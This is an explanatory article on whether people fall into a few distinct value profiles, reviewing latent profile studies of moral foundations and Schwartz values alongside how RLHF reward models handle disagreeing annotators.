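# How many distinct human value profiles exist, and whether preference data can reveal them

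## What is being counted: values, profiles, types and dimensions

Human values are broad goals, such as security, independence or care for others, that people use to judge what to do. Most people hold most of these goals to some degree, and they differ mainly in which they put first when two conflict. Psychologists and sociologists have long used questionnaires to sort those differences into a small number of patterns. AI developers have met the same problem more recently, because they train chatbots on people's judgements about which of two answers is better, and people disagree. Part of the disagreement may come from a few groups who want different things. People in both fields ask how many groups there are, but they often mean different things by the question.

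### Values, preferences and profiles

Much of the survey work rests on the psychologist Schwartz's theory of ten basic values. His *Understanding values* (2022) lists six features that all values share. Values are beliefs tied to feelings, they refer to desirable goals, they hold across situations, and people use them as standards for judging actions, policies and each other. Each person also ranks values by importance, and the relative importance of the values at stake guides the person's choice. A researcher therefore learns rather little from someone calling tradition "very important" without also knowing what that person would give up for it.

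A value profile is the pattern of priorities a person gives to a set of values, such as high care with low authority. It is separate from elevation, which is the person's average score across all items. Someone who rates care 6, fairness 5 and authority 3 has the same profile as someone who rates them 4, 3 and 1. They differ only in elevation, which may just reflect a habit of ticking high numbers. AI researchers sometimes use the term differently. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a short text in which a language model describes the values that seem to lie behind a person's past ratings.

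A stated preference between two AI responses is much narrower than a value profile. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model named Jacob Zuma, while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The person preferred the second answer. Nearly anyone would, whatever their values, so the choice reveals almost nothing about that person's profile. A choice between a blunt and a gentle reply to someone considering divorce might reveal more.

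Even then, recorded preferences are only loosely linked to values. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026; RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback) draws on sixty years of behavioural research to argue that some recorded preferences don't reflect anything stable. People answer questions they have no opinion on, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. They also form preferences on the spot, from whatever considerations the wording brings to mind. And two annotators, the people developers recruit to judge responses, can disagree because one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other emotionally supportive. An analyst who sorted those two into separate groups would have found two interpretations of an instruction rather than two value profiles.

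The number of values on a questionnaire does not determine the number of profiles among the people who fill it in. Ten values allow 3,628,800 strict rankings, so the same ten could go with millions of profiles, or with a single one if everybody agreed. In *Latent Profile Analysis of Human Values*, Schmidt, Seddig and colleagues (2021) measured Schwartz's ten values in 41,293 respondents to the European Social Survey and chose a solution with eight profiles. It is a coincidence that eight is close to ten. The average of a country or social group also does not show which profiles exist within it. In *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values*, Schwartz (2012) reports, with findings from 82 countries, that individuals' priorities differ substantially while the averages of most societal groups follow a similar order.

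### Three readings of "how many"

The question can be read as asking how many types people actually fall into. A type is a group with a real boundary, so a person either belongs to it or does not. Blood groups are types. (Taxometric researchers, who build statistical tests for such boundaries, call a type a taxon.) Height is a dimension, a scale along which people differ by degree. Schwartz's theory contains two candidate dimensions, one between openness to change and conservation, and the other between self-enhancement and self-transcendence, which means concern for the welfare of others. If people are spread smoothly along both, there are no separate types to count, even if a label like "traditionalist" is useful.

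On a practical reading, the question is how many groups summarise a population well enough for some purpose. Clothing sizes work this way. No boundary in human bodies separates medium from large, and a manufacturer who sells three sizes does not contradict one who sells six. In *What are the true clusters?*, Hennig (2015) draws this distinction between "realist" aims, which concern discovering real structure, and "constructive" aims, where researchers split up data for pragmatic reasons. Hennig thinks the line between them is blurry, because researchers can never identify real structure from data alone and have to decide what would count as real. Real categories can also fail to show up in the data. If men and women give much the same answers to an attitude survey, for example, no clustering of the answers will recover sex.

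The useful number of groups varies with the material. Sorensen and colleagues sorted raters into two, four or eight clusters and measured how much usable information about individual raters survived. Two clusters kept 60% of it in a dataset of toxicity ratings and 51% in a US opinion survey, and eight did roughly as well as giving every rater a separate profile. The clusters kept at least 20% on hate speech and moral judgements but predicted less well there. The method may have missed the best groups, or the variation in those ratings may resist grouping, and the researchers could not fully separate the two explanations.

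In the statistical reading, the count is the number of groups a particular dataset can support. Two hundred respondents are too few to estimate twenty groups of ten reliably. With tens of thousands, small differences become detectable, and the fit may keep improving as the analyst adds groups. In the European data of Schmidt and colleagues, two standard criteria were still improving at twenty groups, the largest number they tried. This count depends on the sample size and the choice of questions as well as on the people. The three readings can give different answers for the same population. It could contain no types, while four groups work well for a pollster and the data support twenty.

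### The mixture model

The main statistical tool in both fields is the mixture model, in which each person comes from one of K unobserved groups, each with its own response pattern. Latent class analysis is a mixture model fitted to questionnaire answers, and when the scores are continuous its name is latent profile analysis. For a person's answers x₁ to x_J on J items, the formula is

P(x₁, …, x_J) = Σₖ πₖ · P(x₁ | k) · P(x₂ | k) · … · P(x_J | k)

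where the sum runs over the K groups, πₖ is the share of the population in group k, and P(x₁ | k) is the chance that a member of group k gives answer x₁ to item 1. Multiplying the item probabilities amounts to a strong assumption: within a group, the answer to one item carries no information about the answer to another. Group membership then has to account for every association between items. If people who prize custom also tend to prize obedience, the model attributes this to a group that is high on both. A smooth dimension from traditional to unconventional would produce the same association, so a good fit does not by itself show that types exist.

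Take an invented case with two groups and three yes/no items. The cells give the chance of a "yes".

| Item | Group A (60% of people) | Group B (40% of people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Following family customs matters to me | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Making my own decisions matters to me | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| A state that keeps order matters to me | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Suppose someone answers yes, no, yes. The chance of that pattern is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.504 in group A and 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.040 in group B. Weighting by the group shares gives 0.6 × 0.504 = 0.3024 and 0.4 × 0.040 = 0.0160. Their sum, 0.3184, is the model's probability for the pattern. By Bayes's theorem, the chance that this person belongs to group A is 0.3024 / 0.3184, or about 95%.

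Someone who answers yes, yes, no is harder to place. The same calculation gives 0.0324 for A and 0.0640 for B, or a 34% chance of A and a 66% chance of B. An analyst who assigns everyone to their most likely group will put this person in B, and the final table won't show the 34% chance that they belong in A.

In a real study, software estimates the shares and item probabilities by searching for the numbers that make the observed answers most probable. The analyst chooses K, usually by fitting models with different values of K and comparing them on criteria that often rank them differently.

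Clustering algorithms also require the analyst to choose K, and they return K groups whether or not distinct groups exist. The best-known algorithm, k-means, scatters K points among the data, assigns each person to the nearest point, moves each point to the average of its people, and repeats until nothing changes. A hundred people evenly spaced along a scale from tradition to independence form no distinct groups, yet the best k-means solution is four groups of twenty-five for K = 4 and five groups of twenty for K = 5. Each group has its own average, and an analyst could find a plausible name for it. *An Effective and Efficient Approach for Clusterability Evaluation* (2016) therefore recommends checking that data have cluster structure before running any clustering algorithm.

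Statistical criteria for choosing K can favour too many groups. In *Class enumeration false positive in skew-t family of continuous growth mixture models*, Guerra-Peña, García-Batista and colleagues (2020) simulated people from a single group, measured five times, whose scores were lopsided to a degree often found in social science data. They then fitted mixtures of bell-shaped groups and used the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises complexity, to choose between one group and two. The criterion wrongly favoured two in 41% of samples of 800 people and in 100% of samples of 3,200, so a larger survey does not guard against this error. The second group only accounted for the long tail of the distribution. When they allowed the groups themselves to be lopsided and heavy-tailed, the false positives vanished.

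### What a single reward model loses

AI developers mostly start from comparisons rather than questionnaires. They collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, ask annotators which is better, and use the answers to train a reward model, which scores how good a response is. To build the reward model, they replace a language model's last layer with one that outputs a single number, then adjust the model until the preferred responses tend to get higher numbers. They then train the chatbot to produce responses that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

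The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one response to another depends on the difference between their scores. Writing r(A) and r(B) for the scores,

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding ten points to every score changes none of these percentages, so comparisons can determine only differences in score.

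Suppose two annotators disagree. Ana scores a blunt reply 2 and a gentle one 0, and Ben does the reverse. Each picks their own favourite 88% of the time. If equal numbers of their labels are pooled, the blunt reply wins half of its comparisons, so a single reward model gives the two replies equal scores. It then predicts a 50% chance of either choice, even though both people are quite predictable. The pooled labels would look the same if neither of them cared. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that an even split in anonymous forced choices fits random noise, two lasting camps, or people who would have declined to choose, so the cause is not identifiable even with unlimited data of that kind.

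A middling reply that both annotators score 1.5 would beat the blunt reply in about 60% of pooled comparisons, and the gentle one equally often, so it would rank first although it is neither annotator's favourite. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theorem behind this general tendency. With unlimited data and unrestricted scores, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by how often they beat a randomly drawn alternative, which is essentially the Borda count voting rule. That rule favours broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones.

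If the groups are unequal in size, the larger group's preference overrides the smaller one's. With three annotators like Ana for every one like Ben, the blunt reply wins 69% of pooled comparisons and the single model scores it 0.8 higher for everyone, including Ben. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less, which harms the students who need it. A larger model would not help, because *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) proves that when preferences come from a mixture of differing groups, a single Bradley–Terry model has an error that no increase in its flexibility can remove.

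Their remedy is a mixture of K reward models, each meant to represent one group of annotators. Shen and colleagues choose K before training. If K is too small, people like Ben are grouped with the majority, and if it is too large, each model has few comparisons to learn from. Developers could instead fit a separate model to each user, but Sorensen and colleagues see reasons to group people, including privacy and the risk of over-personalisation.

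*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) instead uses a low-rank reward model, in which each annotator has individual weights on a few shared reward functions. Researchers must also choose how many functions to use, but this is a number of dimensions, and an annotator can fall anywhere along each one.

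## Moral foundations surveys and the profiles they find

One of the most widely used questionnaires in this area comes from moral foundations theory. Haidt and Joseph proposed the theory in 2004 to explain why people with similar moral concerns disagree so fiercely about morality, even within one society. They argued that humans share a small set of moral intuitions, called foundations, and that each culture builds its own morality on them. The original five are care (about suffering), fairness (about cheating and unequal treatment), loyalty to one's group, authority (respect for hierarchy and tradition) and purity (avoiding bodily or spiritual contamination). Researchers usually call care and fairness "individualising", because they protect individuals, and the other three "binding", because they hold groups together.

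*Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2009) reports four studies in which liberals endorsed care and fairness more than the other three foundations, while conservatives endorsed all five more equally. These two candidate profiles are averages for people grouped by the politics they reported. Other researchers have instead grouped people by their survey answers.

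### The questionnaire

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) has 30 scored items in two halves. In the first half, people rate how relevant certain considerations, such as whether someone was cruel, are when they decide whether something is right or wrong. In the second, they rate their agreement with moral statements, such as that respect for authority is something all children need to learn. Both halves use six-point scales. Each of the five foundations has three items in each half, and a person's score on it is the average of the six. A latent profile analysis starts from those five scores.

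The scores only make sense if the items fall into five sets. Researchers check this with factor analysis, which groups items by how closely people's answers to them correlate, whereas latent profile analysis groups the people. A common measure of how well a model fits is the comparative fit index, which is 1 for a perfect model and should conventionally reach 0.95. *Remapping the foundations of morality* (Zakharin and Bates, 2021) lists earlier attempts to fit five factors to the full questionnaire. The index was 0.82 in an online sample of 26,014 Americans, 0.83 in a New Zealand national sample and 0.68 among Swedish students. Five factors usually fitted better than fewer, which gives the theory some support, but the model missed many of the correlations between answers.

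Some of the trouble comes from the format. Each person tends to answer the relevance items somewhat alike, whatever they are about, and does the same with the agreement items. When Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023) added this tendency to the model in *Measuring Morality*, the fit improved greatly across five samples totalling 464,229 people. Zakharin and Bates changed the foundations themselves, splitting loyalty into loyalty to clan and loyalty to country and separating purity from sanctity, which gave seven foundations. Their model fitted well in the sample they built it on and in four others, including data from the United States, Australia and China.

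### Why five foundations became six

In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), Atari, Haidt and colleagues rebuilt the questionnaire from scratch. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, and describes the societies that supply most psychology samples.) Critics had complained that the theory neglected equality, and that "fairness" covered two separate ideas, equality (people should end up with similar amounts) and proportionality (people should get what they have earned). Someone can want hard workers to earn more and still be troubled by inequality, so the two are not opposite ends of one scale.

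The researchers began with 116 statements and cut them to 36 over several rounds of testing, first in the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China, and then in 19 other countries with about 205 people each. The resulting MFQ-2 has six statements for each of six foundations. People rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 to 5, and their score is again the average. If equality and proportionality were one foundation, people who score high on one should also score high on the other. The average correlation across the 19 countries was only 0.21, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It ranged from about zero in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates.

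With the same six factors in every country, the fit index was 0.90, which is better than was usual for the old questionnaire but short of 0.95. A looser model of the pooled data, in which an item may reflect several foundations, reached 0.98. *Proportionality as a predictor of utilitarian sacrifices* (Cantarero, Wnęk and colleagues, 2026) found acceptable fit for a Polish version with 765 people. Atari and colleagues also tested whether people with the same level of concern would answer each item the same way in different countries. By convention, no more than 25% of the parameters in such a test should vary between countries, but 39.5% of those for the baseline answers to the purity items did. They advise caution in comparing countries on purity.

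The revision matters for counting profiles because an analysis can only find groups that differ on something the questionnaire measures. A person who cares a lot about proportionality and very little about equality may get a middling score on a single fairness scale. A group of such people would be hard to detect in studies that used the original MFQ, as most of those below did.

### Studies that group people

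In an early attempt, Haidt, Graham and Joseph (2009) clustered the answers of visitors to a research website and described four groups: secular liberals, libertarians, the religious left and social conservatives. Most later researchers use names from another line of work. In *Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation Predict Different Moral Signatures*, Milojev and colleagues (2014) argued that the five foundations should combine into four to six patterns, and looked for them in a national sample of New Zealanders. They found "high moralists", who score high on all five foundations, "neutrals", who score low on all five, "moderates", who are in between, and "individuators", who score high on care and fairness but lower on the binding foundations.

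Several teams then looked for groups in other populations, usually while studying something else. Greenway, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond the Liberal–Conservative Binary*, ran an experiment on generosity among Christian churchgoers. Shim and Cho (2022), in *Latent profile analysis of ethical consumers in the United States and Malaysia*, wanted to predict who would boycott irresponsible companies. Skalski-Bednarz, Toussaint and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Profile Analysis of Moral Foundations*, surveyed Canadians online to study forgiveness. They also cite a 2013 study in which Weber and Federico found six groups among American undergraduates. Dolan (2025), in *Researchers uncover different hierarchies of moral concern among liberals and conservatives*, describes a cluster analysis that Costa and Moreira used to study political ideology in Portugal. The abstract of *A Latent Profile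 Analysis of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire*, a conference poster by Parnes, Lord and colleagues (2017), reports three classes but does not describe them.

| Study | Sample | K | Groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weber and Federico | US undergraduates | 6 | Six moral outlooks |
| Milojev and colleagues | 3,635 New Zealanders | 4 | High moralists, individuators, moderates, neutrals |
| Parnes and colleagues | Size and population not in the abstract | 3 | Not described |
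| Greenway and colleagues | 313 Christian churchgoers | 4 | High moralists, individuators, moderates, neutrals |
| Shim and Cho | Over 1,000 people in the US and Malaysia | 4 in each country | Enthusiasts, interested and indifferent in both; progressivists (US only); intuitionists (Malaysia only) |
| Skalski-Bednarz and colleagues | 927 Canadians | 3 | High moralists, individuators, neutrals |
| Costa and Moreira | 425 Portuguese adults | 3 | High moralists, individuators, low moralists |

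The studies disagree on K but find some of the same groups. Whenever the researchers describe the groups by their scores, one group scores high on every foundation and another scores low on every foundation. A group that favours care and fairness also appears in New Zealand, Canada and Portugal and among the churchgoers, and the American "progressivists" may be another version of it. Moderates appear in only some of the studies. Skalski-Bednarz and colleagues expected to find them in Canada but didn't. They conjecture that Canadians may hold more polarised attitudes or simply prefer the ends of a rating scale.

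### The elevation problem

If the high and low groups differ only in elevation (their average score across all the foundations), they have the same value profile.

| Group | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High moralist | 5.5 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Neutral | 3.4 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Individuator | 5.4 | 5.2 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 3.8 |

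Now subtract each group's own average from its scores, a step that psychologists call ipsatizing.

| Group | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High moralist | +0.4 | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Neutral | +0.4 | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Individuator | +1.6 | +1.4 | −0.7 | −1.0 | −1.3 |

The first two groups are now identical, which leaves two profiles instead of three. In the raw scores they were the farthest apart of any pair, with a straight-line distance of 4.7, compared with 3.7 between high moralists and individuators. An analyst who clusters raw scores will therefore separate the first two groups first, even though they rank the foundations in the same order and by the same margins.

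Skalski-Bednarz and colleagues write that their high moralists and neutrals have a similar, fairly balanced pattern of scores but differ in strength. Their averages only partly support this. High moralists scored 5.40 on care and 3.89 on authority, a gap of 1.51. The gap was 2.22 for individuators and 0.32 for neutrals, so on this measure the high moralists are closer to the individuators than to the neutrals. The paper also reports a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.58 for care in the whole sample, but the reported group sizes and averages imply a standard deviation of at least 1.04. At least one of these figures must be wrong, so I would not rely much on the exact profiles.

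Elevation is clearer in Atari and colleagues' country averages. Across all six foundations, Egyptians averaged 4.18 on the five-point scale and Japanese respondents averaged 2.73. If we subtract each country's own average, the largest remaining gap between them is 0.31, on loyalty. Ireland and Egypt differ in pattern as well as elevation. Irish purity scores are 0.82 below Ireland's overall average, while Egyptian purity scores are almost exactly at Egypt's, though the earlier warning about comparing purity across countries applies here. The researchers also checked which foundations go together within each country. In 16 of the 19 countries, all six formed a single cluster, as one would expect if much of the variation between people were in elevation.

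These findings don't settle whether elevation reflects real differences in moral concern, a habit of ticking high numbers, or both. Some people do see moral issues everywhere, while others hardly think in those terms. But agreement raises the score on every MFQ-2 item, so a habit of ticking high numbers would also raise all six foundation scores together. Zakharin and Bates found a similar general factor in the original MFQ and called it "general/acquiescence", a name that allows for both explanations. The usual tests for comparing countries don't help much, because if people in one country rated every item lower regardless of content, the result would look the same as weaker moral concern.

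Behaviour might separate the two readings, and the churchgoer study has a little evidence. High moralists described themselves as more generous towards other people than moderates did, but when participants could donate part of their payment for taking part, Greenway and colleagues found no difference between the profiles in total donations. Individuators did give more than the other three groups to a charity run by Muslims. So individuators, who stand out by their pattern, behaved differently, while high moralists, who stand out by their elevation, differed mostly in their self-reports. This is suggestive at best, because with 313 people in four groups, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in total giving.

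Ipsatizing removes people's habit of ticking high or low on everything, along with any real difference in how much they moralise. In the Portuguese study, as Dolan reports, it gave a clearer political contrast than the raw scores: liberals put care and fairness first, and conservatives put loyalty, authority and purity first. But the study's clusters include one group that is high on all five foundations and another that is low on all five. Such groups cannot exist in ipsatized scores, where everyone's average is zero, so the clustering must have used scores that still reflected each person's overall level. The low moralists tended to be on the political right but were less religious than the high moralists, so the split may still be useful to political scientists. Someone counting value profiles would want to see the clustering repeated on the ipsatized scores.

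Another option is to ask people instead which of two wrongs is worse. They then cannot rate both as very serious, so elevation does not affect the data. The comparisons that AI developers collect have the same advantage.

### Whether recurring labels count as replication

Greenway and colleagues present their four profiles as a replication of earlier ones, and finding the same four in a very different sample is some evidence that the pattern is not a fluke. It is hard to say how strong that evidence is, because the samples are mostly small or unusual. In a document on latent profile analysis, researchers at Baylor University (2023) cite one recommendation of 300 to 1,000 participants and another of at least 500. The churchgoer study barely meets the lowest of these figures. The Portuguese study has 425 participants, about 70% of them women, recruited by asking people to invite others. The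 Canadian sample is larger, but the people assigned to its neutral group had on average only a 76% chance of belonging there.

The labels are also relative to the sample. "High" means higher than the other people in the study, so a churchgoer who ranks low on purity within a congregation might rank high within New Zealand as a whole. Two studies can both report individuators even if the people they label that way have different scores. A stricter test would hold the group averages from New Zealand fixed and measure how well they describe the answers of a new sample. Using the MFQ-2 or a different questionnaire would make the test stricter still, because studies that share a questionnaire also share its wording, rating scale and blind spots.

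Even a successful test of that kind would not show that the groups are distinct types. Besides their general factor, Zakharin and Bates found evidence for a "moral tilt" that runs from left-leaning to right-leaning patterns of answers. If people vary smoothly on both, an analyst who fits four groups could well get one high on the general factor, one low, one in the middle and one tilted towards care and fairness. These groups would match the four familiar labels. To tell whether the types are real, researchers need taxometric tests, which look directly for boundaries between groups.

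The fact that the groups predict other things is only weak evidence that they are distinct. *The Effects of the Spatial Distribution of Moral Profiles in New Zealand*, for instance, reports that high moralists are overrepresented in rural electorates and individuators are more visible in urban ones. This makes it unlikely that the answers are pure noise, but the pattern would look much the same if rural people simply scored somewhat higher on the binding foundations.

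Shim and Cho's comparison of the United States and Malaysia is the most informative on this point because it used the same approach in both countries. The three groups found in both places differ in what Shim and Cho call ethical sensitivity, and their names, enthusiasts, interested and indifferent, suggest three levels of one scale. The groups that seem to differ in pattern, the American progressivists and the Malaysian intuitionists, each appeared in only one country. If that reading is right, the groups that replicated differ mostly in elevation.

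## Latent-class studies of Schwartz's basic values

Researchers who group people by Schwartz's basic values usually correct for elevation first, and their samples are far larger than those in the moral foundations studies. Magun and Rudnev, two sociologists in Moscow, and their German colleague Peter Schmidt analyzed much the same European survey data several times and found four groups, then six, then five.

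### Ten values in a circle

Schwartz distinguishes ten values by the goal behind each one. He arranges them in a circle, where neighbouring values have compatible goals and opposite values tend to conflict. In order, they are self-direction (thinking and choosing for oneself), universalism (concern for all people and for nature), benevolence (care for people close by), conformity and tradition, security, power, achievement, hedonism and stimulation. Someone who wants power will often want achievement too, and will tend to care less about universalism.

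The ten values combine into four categories, which form the ends of Schwartz's two dimensions. On one, openness to change (self-direction, stimulation and hedonism) is opposite conservation (security, conformity and tradition). On the other, self-enhancement (achievement and power) is opposite self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism). Researchers also pair neighbouring categories. They call openness and self-enhancement a "personal focus", and conservation and self-transcendence a "social focus". They call openness and self-transcendence "growth", and conservation and self-enhancement "self-protection".

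Schwartz's theory treats the circle of values as a continuum in which neighbouring values shade into one another, so dividing it into ten is a matter of convenience. Schwartz began with eleven values, and a later version of the questionnaire has nineteen. *Basic Human Values of Russians* (Magun and Rudnev, 2013) uses only seven, because researchers could not separate conformity from tradition, benevolence from universalism, or achievement from power in the European data. This does not settle whether people vary continuously, because their priorities could still cluster into a few distinct profiles even if the values themselves form a continuum.

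The European Social Survey, which interviews national samples every two years, measures Schwartz's values with a 21-item version of his Portrait Values Questionnaire. Each item describes a person, such as someone who "looks for adventures and likes to take risks". Respondents say how similar they are to that person, from "not like me at all" (1) to "very much like me" (6). Three items measure universalism, and two measure each of the other values. Researchers often centre, or ipsatize, the answers by subtracting each respondent's mean across the 21 items from each of their answers.

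### Four clusters, then six classes

Magun and Rudnev wanted to look beyond the "average Russian". Most cross-national studies represent a country by its mean, but values vary widely within European countries. The standard deviation within a country averaged 1.18 points on openness versus conservation and 1.06 on self-transcendence versus self-enhancement. They calculated that the range covering two thirds of a country's people was wider than the gap between the two most distant country averages.

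They therefore pooled 58,742 people from 32 countries, ignored nationality and ran k-means on the 21 answers. They chose four clusters using the gap statistic, which compares how tight the clusters are with how tight they would be in data with no real clusters. People in one cluster (14% of the sample) had the strongest preference for openness, and those in another (25%) had the strongest preference for conservation. People in the third cluster (23%) favoured self-transcendence over self-enhancement by the widest margin, while those in the largest (38%) rated the two almost equally. Plotted on the two dimensions, the clusters form a rhombus. K-means also tends to space four centres around the middle when the data form a single round cloud, so the layout alone is not evidence of types.

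All four clusters appeared in every country. About 81% of Russians belonged to either the conservation cluster or the largest cluster. The other 19% had values more typical of countries such as France, Sweden or Switzerland.

Magun and Rudnev had used k-means in this way since 2008. They and Schmidt switched to latent profile analysis in a 2012 working paper, *Within and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe*, before the 2013 paper appeared. They used the centred answers of 61,299 people in 33 countries, mostly from the same survey round, and stopped at six classes because a seventh did not significantly improve the fit. To their surprise, the largest class, with 38% of Europeans, had hardly any preferences. Its members' centred answers were on average 0.7 points from zero, compared with 1.5 for the 9% in the class with the strongest preferences.

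The two classes probably differ in response style, as the researchers acknowledge. Centring removes elevation (a person's average rating) but leaves spread (how much of the scale they use). Suppose one person rates three portraits 5, 4 and 3, and another rates them 6, 4 and 2. Their centred scores are +1, 0, −1 and +2, 0, −2. Both rank the portraits in the same order, but the second person may hold stronger views or may just tend to use the ends of scales.

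Magun and colleagues reply that response style cannot fully explain the classes, because they also differ in direction, with two putting openness ahead of conservation and three doing the reverse. This is a fair defence of the classes as a whole, but it is weaker for pairs that differ mainly in strength. For example, the class with the most pronounced preferences and another containing 23% of Europeans both favour conservation and self-transcendence, the second more mildly.

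### The five-class typology

The journal article that followed has almost the same title. In it, Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt (2015), in *Within-and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe*, report five classes in 29 countries. They had dropped the data from earlier survey rounds, and they had replaced centring with a "method factor", which Rudnev, Magun and Schmidt (2014), in *The Stability of the Value Typology of Europeans*, explain in more detail. The model gives each person i a number uᵢ that shifts all 21 of their answers up or down together:

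tendency to endorse item j = level of item j in the person's class + uᵢ

Without uᵢ, people who differ only in elevation might end up in separate classes. Including it means that the classes mainly reflect differences in which portraits people rate above others. Unlike centring, the method factor does not assume that the step from 1 to 2 on the scale is as big as the step from 5 to 6. (The 2014 paper gives the factor's effect on every item as zero and its mean as one. The two numbers have presumably been swapped, since a factor with zero effect on every item would do nothing.) Like centring, uᵢ corrects for elevation but not for spread, because it moves every answer in the same direction.

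The big class without preferences disappeared. It is hard to say why, because the countries and the statistical model changed at the same time. The shares below come from Magun and Rudnev's Russian-language paper *Европейская ценностная типология и базовые ценности россиян* (2015), which applied the typology to three survey rounds.

| Class | Typical priorities | 2008 | 2010 | 2012 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
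| Growth | Openness well above conservation, self-transcendence well above self-enhancement | 16% | 18% | 16% |
| Strong social focus | Conservation and self-transcendence, by a wide margin | 18% | 16% | 15% |
| Weak social focus | The same, by a smaller margin | 26% | 28% | 30% |
| Weak personal focus | Between weak social and strong personal focus | 23% | 21% | 21% |
| Strong personal focus | Openness well above conservation, self-enhancement almost level with self-transcendence | 17% | 17% | 18% |

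Four of the five classes, which together contain more than 80% of Europeans, lie along one diagonal of the value map, from strong social focus to strong personal focus. Their names describe positions on that diagonal, and dividing a continuous distribution of people into four groups would give much the same result.

Magun and Rudnev explain the diagonal as a form of social exchange. In their account, people who put others first expect guidance and protection in return, so they also value conservation, while people who put themselves first can't count on help and so value independence. They describe the Growth class as altruists who ask for nothing back. Age probably explains part of the diagonal too. In their 2013 regressions, which controlled for country, sex and family background, people over 70 scored 1.64 points lower than teenagers on openness versus conservation and 0.83 points higher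 on self-transcendence versus self-enhancement. Both scores changed steadily across the age bands in between. We would expect this gradual change if people vary along a scale, but a slowly changing mix of types would produce the same averages.

The Growth class lies off the diagonal, and its share varies most between countries. It included only 2–3% of Russians, compared with averages of 24–36% in Scandinavia and Western Europe. In 2008, the correlation between a country's share of this class and its national income per head was 0.91. Most separate value scores correlated less strongly with income, which Magun and Rudnev count in favour of the typology. But the average importance of self-direction had a correlation of 0.87, so the typology's advantage over that single score is small.

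### Testing the typology over time

Rudnev and colleagues did more than most researchers to check their typology. They used data from 155,467 respondents in the 2008, 2010 and 2012 rounds to test how far the classes were invariant, meaning the same in different samples. Configural invariance requires the same number of classes with broadly similar patterns of answers. Full invariance requires every response probability to be equal across the rounds, while partial invariance requires only some to be equal.

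The researchers first fitted models with one to ten classes to each round separately. The usual criteria kept improving as they added classes, so they relied on a test of whether K classes fit better than K − 1. In all three rounds, five classes fit better than four, but six did not fit significantly better than five. Across rounds, the response probabilities of corresponding classes had correlations between 0.976 and 0.997. These correlations probably overstate the match a little, because some portraits are popular with nearly everyone, so even quite different classes would correlate. Still, the ordering of the classes on each item also hardly changed, and configural invariance looks secure.

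Full invariance clearly failed. For partial invariance, the researchers held equal the probabilities that had not differed significantly between rounds and let the rest, almost a quarter, vary. A formal test rejected this model too. They accepted it anyway, because with so many respondents the test can reject a model over trivial differences, and because the Bayesian information criterion worsened by only 0.01%. That percentage is misleading, since the criterion's total size depends on the sample. The actual difference was 752 points, and analysts often treat a difference of ten as very strong evidence against the model with the worse score. A better argument for the typology is that 96% of the shifts in probability were ten percentage points or less. Rudnev and colleagues also note that nobody has established how many probabilities must match before researchers can safely compare class sizes.

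They conclude that the classification "reflects the natural structure of European societies". The evidence makes it unlikely that the five classes are an accident of one sample, but it doesn't show that Europeans come in five types. Dividing a smooth distribution into five groups would also give similar results each time if the distribution kept its shape. If someone sorted adult heights into five groups in 2008 and again in 2012, the group averages would hardly change. The three rounds also used the same questionnaire and statistical model, so any groups created by either would recur too. Each round interviewed new people, so finding out whether individuals stay in their class would require a study that questions the same people again.

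### Two classes among students

*A Latent Class Analysis of Personal Values in Young Adults* (Smack, Herzhoff and colleagues, 2017) found only two classes among 1,308 undergraduates, labelled social-focused (1,098 students, 84%) and personal-focused (210 students, 16%). These labels match the ends of the European diagonal, so the studies agree more on the main direction in which people differ than on the number of groups. A smaller sample supports fewer classes, and students, who are much closer in age than the general population, may also have less varied values.

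*Value profiles of emerging adults* reports four profiles, whether the analysts used the ten basic values or the four broader categories. They also compared the profiles on helpfulness towards others, leadership style and ways of thinking about identity. Ordinary regressions on the value scores gave similar results, so sorting people into profiles may not add much to knowing their scores, at least for those outcomes.

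### Value groups against age and country

In *Predictive Evaluation of Human Value Segmentations*, Albers, Mørup and colleagues (2022) compared latent classes with demographic groups, such as the age and nationality groups pollsters often use. Their data came from 51,641 respondents to the 2008 round of the European Social Survey in 29 countries. They fitted each grouping to 80% of the respondents and measured how much probability it assigned to the answers of the remaining 20%. Five latent classes predicted these answers better than any of the demographic groupings, which included two genders, 29 countries, 86 ages and 12 combinations of region and age band. Age and country did better than gender, which was barely better than a random grouping.

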